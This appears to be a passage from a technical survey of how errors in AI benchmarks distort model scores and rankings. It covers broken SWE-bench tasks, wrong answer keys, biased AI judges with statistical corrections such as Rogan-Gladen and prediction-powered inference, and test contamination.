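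If nobody could solve those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so score gains would have had to slow even if models kept improving as fast as before. But the ceiling is not strict, since GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The company took this as a sign that the model had been exposed to the tasks during training.

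OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and together identified 249 as broken.

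The best model on SWE-bench Pro passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587, but only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, depending on which review is right. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps 105 or more, so the share of sound tasks was not a ceiling on the score. Models can pass broken tasks because some reject only certain correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones. The engineers named tests that check too little as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The measured score could therefore be too high or too low.

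The engineers saw only flagged tasks, so it is unknown how many of the other 445 tasks are broken or how often the engineers would have judged a sound task to be broken. A LessWrong page, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports a separate audit of the whole set that classed 15–24% of tasks as unsolvable. This does not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's 30%, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

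OpenAI published no corrected ranking for either benchmark. Both audits weaken claims about absolute performance levels and about a slowdown in progress, but it is unclear whether they overturn any comparison between models.

### Wrong solutions that pass

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started with tasks that a model had failed. Such an audit can find correct answers marked wrong, but it will mostly miss wrong answers marked right, because those count as successes. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, and reviewers find that the tests wrongly rejected 60 of its 100 failures. Correcting these raises the score from 80% to 92%. If 40 of the 400 passes were also wrong, the true score is 84%, so correcting only the failures moved the score from 4 points too low to 8 points too high.

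In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined SWE-bench patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. GPT-4o wrote additional tests for each task, and the researchers ran them on the agent's patch and on the gold patch, the fix that the project's developers had written. If the results differed, two of the researchers checked why. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing values. The original test only covered points with both coordinates missing, so a patch that crashed when only one was missing had passed.

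The new tests showed that the original tests were inadequate for 36 tasks, 26 of them in SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues also repaired the log-reading program, which had misread test names when a log entry ran over two lines. Together, the two changes revealed 345 wrong patches that had counted as successes, 176 in the smaller, 300-task SWE-bench Lite and 169 in Verified.

Here the rankings changed for 18 of 44 entries on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. On Verified, Amazon's coding agent went from sole first place to being tied for first with an agent called devlo. The average Verified entry lost only about four of the 500 tasks, less than one percentage point, but the scores were close enough for that to change the rankings.

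Small audits can be one-sided too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests statistical reasoning, reviewed the answer key only for questions that at most one model had answered correctly. The review found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school exam, but it would have missed any wrong answer that two or more models matched.

### FrontierMath and MMLU

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review of every tier had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it released a corrected version on June 12. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), this version repaired 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

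Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that FrontierMath scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar. The formula predicts this when a faulty key rejects right answers from all models at about the same rate. Earlier statements about how much of FrontierMath models could solve were too pessimistic, but most comparisons between models still held.

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), annotators reviewed questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. They checked whether each question was clear, whether it had exactly one right answer, and whether the key gave that answer. Wrong keys were especially common in virology, while ambiguous questions were the main problem in some other subjects. The corrected set is called MMLU-Redux.

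*Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a preprint of December 1, 2026, in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for further errors. They compared the answers of twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions. On 69 of these, all twelve models gave the same answer and the key gave a different one. The researchers could resolve 63 of the 69 cases. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61.

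Correcting those keys adds the same 61 right answers, about 1.1 points, to every model's total, so it cannot change the order of the twelve. Correcting errors on which the models split can change the order, but a search for unanimous opposition to the key misses those errors. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 keys among the questions, and the twelve models unanimously opposed only 34 of those wrong keys, or 40%. If that share holds across all the questions, the 63 confirmed errors imply about 160 in total, or 3% of the questions.

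*From Small to Large* (2026) used another model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit medical test questions that models had missed or disagreed on. Claude judged the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions that twelve models all missed, and for 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models had chosen the same answer. Dropping the 65 questions cannot change the order of the models, because every model missed them, but dropping the 60 could.

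No clinicians independently checked those flags, which matters because models share mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), a study of questions about images, found that when two models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% when the items were randomly shuffled. Wrong keys may explain part of that agreement, but similar training data could explain much of it, so agreement among models only identifies possible errors in the key for an expert to check.

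### Finding bad items from patterns of results

When an answer key is wrong, strong models lose the point for giving the right answer, while some weaker models gain it by mistakenly choosing the keyed answer. Truong and colleagues use such patterns to decide which items experts should review.

They start by assuming that a model's total score captures everything the results reveal about its ability, as people implicitly do when they compare totals. They show that this assumption leads to the simplest item response model, in which a stronger model is more likely to get every item right. It follows that no two items should be negatively correlated. Three signals measure departures from this:

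- Tetrachoric correlation compares two items at a time. Suppose that, of 90 models, 10 get both items right, 20 get neither, 20 get only the first and 40 get only the second. The correlation has the same sign as $10 \times 20 - 20 \times 40 = -600$, so it is negative. Averaging an item's correlations with all the other items gives its signal.
- Item scalability adds up the item's covariances with all the others and compares the sum with the variation expected by chance. With $X_j$ for the results on item $j$, it is proportional to

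$$\frac{\sum_{k \neq j} \text{Cov}(X_j, X_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k \neq j} \text{Var}(X_j)\,\text{Var}(X_k)}}.$$

- Item-total correlation is the ordinary correlation between the results on one item and the models' total scores.

For the expert check, the researchers used results from 40 to 91 models on each of nine benchmarks. They ranked the items by tetrachoric correlation and gave the 50 most suspicious from each benchmark to reviewers, such as two licensed medical professionals for the medical tests. On the benchmark where the method worked best, the reviewers confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50 items (84% precision). For comparison, 50 GSM8K questions drawn at random would contain four or five of the 88 that an earlier revision had marked as invalid. The GSM8K reviewer also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier revision had missed.

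One flagged item in AIR-Bench, a safety test, used Australian slang to ask for a demeaning story about a "bird", meaning a woman. Models that misunderstood the word and wrote about actual birds got better safety scores than models that understood it.

High precision among 50 flagged items doesn't show how many bad items remain. In the GSM8K data, no single signal found all the known errors, and the three signals flagged different questions. These methods rely on correlations, so they cannot flag an item that every model fails, because its scores don't vary. Unanimous disagreement with the key can reveal some of those items, so the two approaches complement each other.

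The method can also flag valid items. If an item requires a skill that most of the test does not, it may correlate negatively with the rest even though nothing is wrong with it. The method needs many varied models, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, far more than most evaluators run on a new test.

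They also tried a language model, OpenAI's o1, as a first reviewer, giving it the first 100 GSM8K questions with their keys and some sample answers. About 30 of the questions were invalid, and when o1 called a question invalid, it was right 98% of the time. In 93% of the invalid cases, the question and key were fine, but the grading software misread correct answers.

### Repair, removal and new versions

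Repairing a faulty item keeps it in the test, so the mix of topics and difficulty stays the same. If the question is sound and only the key or grader is wrong, evaluators can rescore the answers they already have. Yu and colleagues rescored stored patches this way, without rerunning the agents. If the question's wording changes, every model has to answer the new version.

Changes to a benchmark can also introduce new errors. MMLU-Pro makes MMLU harder by expanding the choices from four to ten, and a language model wrote the additional wrong options. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces many wrong keys to these added options. In one virology question, the original correct answer was a form of controlled cell death. A new option, that the virus makes the cell explode through rapid replication, is also defensible, but the key marks it as wrong.

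Removing faulty items is quicker than correcting them, but it can change what the test measures. Suppose a test has 800 easy items and 200 hard ones, and a model would get 95% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones if all the keys were right. Its score should be 86%. If the evaluator drops 100 faulty hard items, the model scores 90% on the remaining 900, because hard items now make up 11% of the test instead of 20%. Reweighting the test so that each remaining hard item counts double can restore the original mix, if those items resemble the ones removed.

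Removing the flawed tasks found by a one-sided audit inflates scores further. If OpenAI had dropped the 82 flawed tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the score of a model that had passed 404 of the other 418 tasks and none of the 82 would have risen from 80.8% to 96.7%, and any wrong passes would still have counted. Deleting items based on statistical signals alone removes valid items that test unusual skills, which makes the remaining test look more consistent and penalizes models that are good at those skills.

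Whichever remedy evaluators choose, they need to rescore all models on the same version. Suppose an old model with a true accuracy of 60% scored 42% on a test that rejected right answers on 30% of its items. A new model with a true accuracy of 70% then takes the corrected test. A chart that joins the two scores would show a gain of 28 points, but the real gain is 10. Epoch AI kept the first version of FrontierMath available alongside the second, so readers can tell which version an older score belongs to.

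## How do errors by AI judges change results, and how are they corrected?

Essays, medical explanations and refusals can be right in many wordings, so an answer key doesn't work for them, and evaluators often use an AI judge instead. As *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes, the judge receives each output with its context, such as the question and a scoring guide, and returns a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on the practice, describes two main forms. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score. Single-answer grading needs fewer judgments when there are many models, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. However, it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift if the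 judge model changes.

### Sensitivity and specificity

When the verdict is yes or no, two numbers describe the judge's errors. Sensitivity ($Se$) is the probability that the judge says yes when the right verdict is yes, and specificity ($Sp$) is the probability that it says no when the right verdict is no. The right verdict usually means the one human experts would give. The formula for a faulty answer key then applies to the judge too. If the true rate of yes is $a$, the judge reports on average

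$$x = Se \cdot a + (1-Sp)(1-a).$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. This judge overstates a model's accuracy if the true value is below 75% and understates it if the true value is above 75%. A model with a true accuracy of 30% scores 48%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 84%.

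Evaluators often defend an AI judge by reporting how often it agrees with humans, but agreement is a weak measure of bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge with 85% agreement can make a model's score 15 points too high or too low if all the judge's errors go in the same direction. Without further assumptions, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each of two models to guarantee ranking them correctly when they are two points apart.

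### Order, length, own output and scale direction

The best-known biases of AI judges depend on features of an answer that are unrelated to its quality. Studies from 2023 onwards found that judges favour longer answers, answers they wrote themselves, and answers in a certain position in the prompt. Evaluators can correct for position by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results. Length is harder to correct for, because a model that tends to write long answers gains on every item, which can change its rank.

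*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found no sign that its AI judge favoured Claude, the one model of the four tested that came from the judge's own vendor, Anthropic. The judge's net error was −4.1 points on Claude's outputs and −3.9 points on the others. This evidence is limited because the judge made only 24 errors in all, and it only had to match recommended titles to catalogue entries, a task where a preference for one model's style could have little effect.

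Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether AI judges follow the descriptions in a scoring guide or are biased by the numbers attached to them. The researchers took guides in which 5 meant excellent and 1 meant poor, and reversed the numbers without changing the descriptions. A judge that follows the descriptions should then give a 1 where it used to give a 5. The researchers converted the reversed scores back (on a five-point scale, by subtracting them from 6) and counted how often they matched the originals. Judges don't always repeat their own scores, even at temperature zero, so the researchers also ran the original guide twice and used the agreement between those runs as a baseline.

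In tests of seven judges on five benchmarks, reversing the rating scale lowered exact agreement by more than 2 percentage points beyond the baseline in 30 of the 35 combinations. On SummEval, a set of 1,600 rated summaries, Google's Gemma 4 31B matched its own scores 97.7% of the time on a plain repeat but only 80.8% after the reversal. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, agreement fell from 86.2% to 81.9%. The reversal therefore caused about four times as much added disagreement in Gemma as in GPT-5.4, although the two look equally robust if only their agreement after the reversal is compared.

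The effect on rankings varied widely between judges. On BiGGen-Bench, a set of responses with a separate scoring guide for each, five judges ranked the systems identically in both directions. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.29. Kim and colleagues recommend scoring in both directions and averaging. Averaging raised agreement with human ratings of individual outputs in 13 of 14 cases, mostly by small amounts, and some of the gain may come just from having a second score.

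### Different judges, different conclusions

Changing the judge can reverse a finding even when the answers stay the same. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) generated questions from simulated mental health patients in many writing styles and collected about 29,000 answers from three models. Three small open-weight judges (7 to 13 billion parameters) then recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, seek medical care, or get a test or see a specialist.

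Two AI judges, OLMo and Qwen, produced opposite results from the same set of answers to patients writing at an eighth-grade level. According to OLMo's judgments, patients who left out details were more often told to seek care than patients who were careful about details. Qwen's judgments showed the opposite, and both differences were statistically significant. More answers would not resolve the disagreement, because it comes from the judges. There were no clinicians' labels to show which judge, if either, was right.

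Overall agreement between the judges was close to chance, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.118, where 0 means chance agreement. Raw percentages could make agreement look stronger. On tests and specialists, the judges agreed on at least 96% of answers, but mainly because they all said no to nearly everything, and kappa was zero for two of the three pairs of judges. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing their agreement. Larger judges may agree more, though shared training could also give them the same mistakes.

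A judge can also affect what a benchmark appears to measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks whose scores barely varied or depended on formatting. They calculated how similarly each pair of the remaining benchmarks ranked the models. If benchmarks measure what their names suggest, two tests of reasoning should rank models more similarly than a test of reasoning and a test of refusal.

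The researchers ran a regression on the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks to test whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicted similar rankings. When they divided formats into those with an AI judge and those without, the coefficient was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept. When they separated multiple choice, exact match and AI judge, the coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept, so a shared concept also had some predictive value.

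This result doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, because all the judged benchmarks asked for free-form answers and some models may be better at writing those. Still, if a model ranks first on one benchmark with an AI judge, ranking first on another is weaker confirmation than ranking first on a benchmark scored another way.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the formula for the observed rate can be solved for the true rate:

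$$a = \frac{x + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests that misclassify some patients. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of a model's outputs as harmful. The corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.10 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.05}{0.85} \approx 5.9\%.$$

Out of 1,000 outputs, about 59 are harmful, and the judge flags 53 of them. It also wrongly flags 47 of the 941 harmless ones, for a total of 100 flags. Nearly half of the flags are false alarms, even though the judge classifies about 95% of the outputs correctly.

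In practice, the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a smaller group of outputs that humans have labelled and the judge has also scored. This adds chance error. With $n$ judged outputs, and human labels for $k_1$ harmful and $k_0$ harmless ones, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{Se+Sp-1}\sqrt{\frac{x(1-x)}{n} + (1-a)^2\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{k_0} + a^2\frac{Se(1-Se)}{k_1}}.$$

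With 10,000 judged outputs and 100 labels each for harmful and harmless outputs, the standard error is 2.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 11%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's specificity, because most outputs are harmless and a small change in the false alarm rate affects all of them. A rule derived by Lee and colleagues for dividing the labels would assign about 173 of the 200 to harmless outputs, which lowers the standard error to 1.9 points.

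Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena win rates for six older models, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The correction reduced the bias for every model, and the 95% intervals contained the win rate from human votes at least 95% of the time. However, the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so they could distinguish only models whose win rates were far apart.

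The correction fails if the judge flags too little or the calibration set is too small:

- If the observed rate is below the false alarm rate, the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a specificity of 0.968 and set the result to zero whenever the observed rate fell below 3.2%.
- For one catalogue in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity rested on three labels. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero.
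- In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge checked conversations with agents that handled transactions. In one batch it flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No value of the sensitivity can turn zero flags into an estimate of 23.

### When the judge errs more on one model

To save labels, an evaluator may measure the judge's error rates once and use them to correct every model's score. This assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every model. Suppose model A has a true accuracy of 82% and model B has 80%. The judge accepts 90% of right answers from both, but it accepts 20% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's, perhaps because B's are more fluent. The raw scores are 77.4% for A and 80% for B, so the ranking is wrong. Correcting both scores with the error rates for A gives 82% for A and 85.7% for B. The correction widens B's false lead from 2.6 to 3.7 points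 because it divides the gap between the raw scores by $Se+Sp-1$, which is 0.7 here.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, scored answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions. The table shows $Se+Sp-1$ for each pair of judge and answering model. This value is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

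| Subject | Judge | On Gemma 3's answers | On Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Favouritism within the Gemma family can't fully explain this, because one of the judges was Mistral Large. A correction that assumed the same judge error rates for both models ranked the wrong one first with high confidence. Raw scores could also reverse the ranking. In math, the models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but Mistral Large's verdicts put the weaker model 4.6 points ahead.

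Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before using the same rates for all of them. If $Se+Sp-1$ clearly differs between models, the evaluator should not share the rates. Even if the interval for the difference includes zero, sharing may not be safe. This check requires much of the labelling that sharing was supposed to save. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead offers a maximum likelihood method that builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. One version lets those rates vary between groups of outputs.

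Rankings are especially vulnerable when a judge is weaker than the models it scores. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to MMLU questions as the answer key, then simulated better models by changing some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers to right ones. If a better model correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong, the judge marks that answer wrong. Once the models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, they can improve only on questions it gets wrong, so the ranking can come out exactly backwards. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B as the judge was right on 79% of the questions but got the order of the ten leading models badly wrong.

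### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a different correction, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It does not need the sensitivity or the specificity. The evaluator takes the judge's average over many outputs and adds the average difference between human and judge on a few. With $j_i$ for the judge's verdict on output $i$ and $h_i$ for the human label, the estimate and its variance are

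$$\hat{a} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} j_i + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(h_i - j_i), \qquad \text{Var}(\hat{a}) = \frac{\text{Var}(j)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(h-j)}{k},$$

where the $n$ judged outputs and the $k$ labelled ones are separate random samples. Judging more outputs shrinks only the first term. The second depends on the number of human labels and on how unpredictably the judge differs from them.

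If the judge is poor, the second term can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{a}_\lambda = \bar{h}_k + \lambda(\bar{j}_n - \bar{j}_k).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the judge has no influence, and at $\lambda = 1$ the formula is the ordinary version. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels, and is about 0.51 for the judge that flagged 10% of outputs as harmful. The next table compares the methods for this judge, with 10,000 judged outputs and 200 human labels on a random sample.

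| Method | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | +4.1 | 0.3 |
| 200 human labels alone | 0 | 1.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen | about 0 | 1.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | 1.6 |
| Tuned version | about 0 | 1.2 |

The estimate from the judge alone looks the most precise but is the furthest from the truth. The order of the other methods fits a general result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that no method does better than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference for yes-or-no verdicts under the same sampling.

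These results assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under study. Suppose reviewers instead label a set in which half the outputs are harmful, to get enough harmful examples. The judge flags 47.5% of that set, 2.5 points less than the true 50%. Adding 2.5 points to the 10% it flags among the outputs under study gives 12.5%, which is further from the true 5.9% than the uncorrected 10%. If the evaluator knows how likely each output was to enter the labelled set, reweighting the labelled outputs can correct this error.

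Rogan-Gladen still gives 5.9% here because it uses the error rates on harmful and harmless outputs separately, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. But if the reviewers' harmful examples are unusually blatant, the judge's sensitivity will look too high, and the corrected rate will be too low. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when evaluators can draw a fresh random sample from each model. Rogan-Gladen suits an older calibration set with a different share of harmful outputs, provided its outputs are about as easy for the judge to classify as the ones being evaluated.

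### How many human labels can a judge save?

In the table, the tuned estimate is about as precise as 354 human labels without a judge, so the judge stretched 200 labels by a factor of 1.8. Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on this factor. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, then for yes-or-no scores and random sampling, no unbiased method can stretch the labels by more than

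$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

however many outputs the judge scores. They also proved that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds. The factor is then at most two.

Suppose a model gets 90% of items right. A judge that approved every answer would agree with humans 90% of the time but add no information. A useful judge has to identify the 10% of answers that are wrong, which is difficult if it misjudges 10% of answers itself. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the squared correlation between the judge's labels and human labels ($\rho^2$) is 0.39, so combining the judge's labels with 200 human labels gives at most the precision of 328 human labels alone.

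Dorner and colleagues tested the limit with 2024 models on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended chat. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor stayed below two, and often well below it on MMLU, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead helped somewhat, but the factor was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

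The models in these tests are now old, but the theorem concerns the judge's accuracy relative to the tested model, so it still applies to better judges if the tested models improve as well. The limit can be higher where judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to ten.

Lee and colleagues later examined when a judge reduces the number of human labels needed under the Rogan-Gladen correction. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when the true rate is 50%, and about 93% when the true rate is 10% or 90%. None of the seven judges tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena comparisons, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference requires less accuracy from the judge,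 because with the best weight it is never less precise than the human labels alone.

AI judges save the fewest human labels when harms are rare. If only 1% of outputs were harmful, instead of 5.9%, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 would flag far more harmless outputs than harmful ones. Combining its verdicts with 200 human labels would then be equivalent to having only about 230 human labels.

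## What changes when a model has seen the test, and do rankings survive?

Developers can contaminate a model without meaning to cheat, because language models learn from internet text, which often includes published tests. The effect on a model's score and rank depends on what test material was in its training data.

### Three kinds of exposure

Exact exposure means that the training data contain the item itself, often with its answer, so the model can recall the answer instead of working it out. If a share $c$ of the items is exposed, and exposure raises the model's accuracy on those items from $p$ to $r$, its score rises by

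$$c\,(r-p).$$

If a model has seen a tenth of the test items and its accuracy on them rises from 60% to 95%, its overall score rises by 3.5 points. A stronger model that would have got 90% of those items right without seeing them gains only half a point if it also reaches 95%. Equal exposure can therefore make a weak model look closer to a strong one than it is.

In paraphrased exposure, the model has seen a reworded, translated or lightly edited version of a test item, such as a forum post that retells a math problem with different names. Models recall answers less reliably from these versions than from an exact copy, so the gain per item is probably smaller. But a search for matching text misses them, so evaluators can easily underestimate how many items are affected.

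A model can also train on other items of the same kind, such as thousands of multiple-choice science questions from outside the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't consider it malpractice, and it isn't contamination, because the model never saw the test's own items. This training can also raise accuracy on new items of that kind, so the higher score may be a correct estimate of generalized accuracy. The score is misleading only as evidence of something broader, such as reasoning ability.

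Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that one family of models may look better than another because it had more task-specific training. Differences in this training can also make abilities seem to emerge suddenly once models reach a certain size. Most of these jumps disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same task-specific training before the test.

An early study, *Task Contamination* (2023), searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models built on Meta's LLaMA, for examples of the tested tasks. It concluded that even small sets of examples could raise scores. But its comparison of the chat models with LLaMA can't isolate the effect of those examples, because the fine-tuning also taught the models to follow instructions.

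### Searching the training data and the outputs

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen the test is to search its training data, which usually only the developer can do. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks for agents with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and items with similar meaning. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) audited about 6 million training and validation examples from 309 source tasks. Both audits covered only data for later training and left out the much larger body of text the underlying models had already learned from.

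Developers also have to decide how much overlap between training and test data to tolerate. According to *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, Tulu 3's developers exclude a training dataset if it overlaps with more than 2% of their evaluation suite. Leaking 2% of a test's items can raise a score by at most 2 points. That hardly matters for a model's absolute score, but it can reorder models whose scores are close.

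Outsiders can look for traces of exposure in a model's outputs, for example by giving the model part of an item and checking whether it recites the rest. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* recounts that OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of a problem and its solution from the task's ID number alone. Recitation is strong evidence of exposure, but it doesn't measure how many points the model gained. A model may also have learned from an item without being able to recite it.

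A statistical test can use the order of the items. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other. The evaluator shuffles the items $R$ times and counts the number $k$ of shuffled versions to which the model assigns at least as high a probability as to the original. The p-value is

$$\frac{k+1}{R+1}.$$

If the model assigns a higher probability to the test items in their original order than in any of 999 shuffled orders, the p-value is 0.001. This test requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers don't offer. It can give a false positive if the published items run from easy to hard, and it misses contamination if the model saw the items scattered across many web pages.

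### Comparing old items with new ones

Evaluators can also write a new test by closely following the procedure used to create the old one. A model that had memorized the old items should do worse on the new ones. But a model could also do worse because the new items are harder. A study of image classifiers from before the era of large language models illustrates this problem.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They drew 10,000 new images from the same website and period, and gave workers the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. To find out why, they split the drop into three parts:

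$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptation to the old test}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{change in difficulty}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}.$$

Here $A_S$ and $A_{S'}$ are a model's accuracies on the old and new tests, and $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ are its accuracies on the populations they came from. With 10,000 images, chance explains only about one point in either direction. Results from one model can't separate the other two parts, but comparing many models can help. Researchers had tuned models to the old test for years, so if adaptation were the cause, later models should have lost more. They lost less. AlexNet, from 2012, fell by 12.5 points, and the best model in the study fell by 10.7. With only the easiest new images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. The new images were apparently harder, even though they were meant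 to match the old ones.

A drop in score on a new test is therefore weak evidence of contamination by itself. The evidence is stronger if one language model falls by 13 points while others of similar strength fall by 5. But this comparison misses exposure to the old test that all the models share. It also misses training on the test task, which raises scores on both old and new items.

Dates offer another comparison. A model can't have trained on items that first appeared after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. If it does much better on earlier items, exposure may be the reason, but the later items may also be harder. A second model whose cutoff precedes both sets can help separate the two explanations. Suppose the tested model scores 80% on earlier items and 68% on later ones, and the older model scores 62% and 56%. The estimated effect of exposure is then

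$$(80-68)-(62-56) = 6 \text{ points}.$$

This assumes that a change in difficulty would lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one model is much stronger. The comparison also fails if a "new" item is a copy of an old one, or if the developer continued training the model after the stated cutoff.

### Rewording the questions

Rewording test questions shows whether a model relies on the published wording. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase nearly 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, five times each. They tested 34 models and simulated 1,000 mixed versions of each benchmark, choosing one of the six wordings of each question at random. With the original wording of MMLU, 28 models scored above the typical range for the mixed versions,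 five scored within it, and one scored below it. These counts don't show how large the losses were, because MMLU has so many questions that even a small loss would put a model outside the range.

Lunardi and colleagues suspect that contamination contributed, because more models tended to do better with the original wording on older benchmarks. But with only six benchmarks, this correlation (−0.33) was not significant. All six date from 2017 to 2020, before any of the models, so there was no unexposed benchmark for comparison. Some paraphrases may also have been less clear than the originals, and the researchers had not yet checked them by hand.

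The method can also miss contamination, because the answer options kept their original wording and order. A model that had memorized the right option could still recognize it after the question was paraphrased.

### Dropping exposed items and hiding the test

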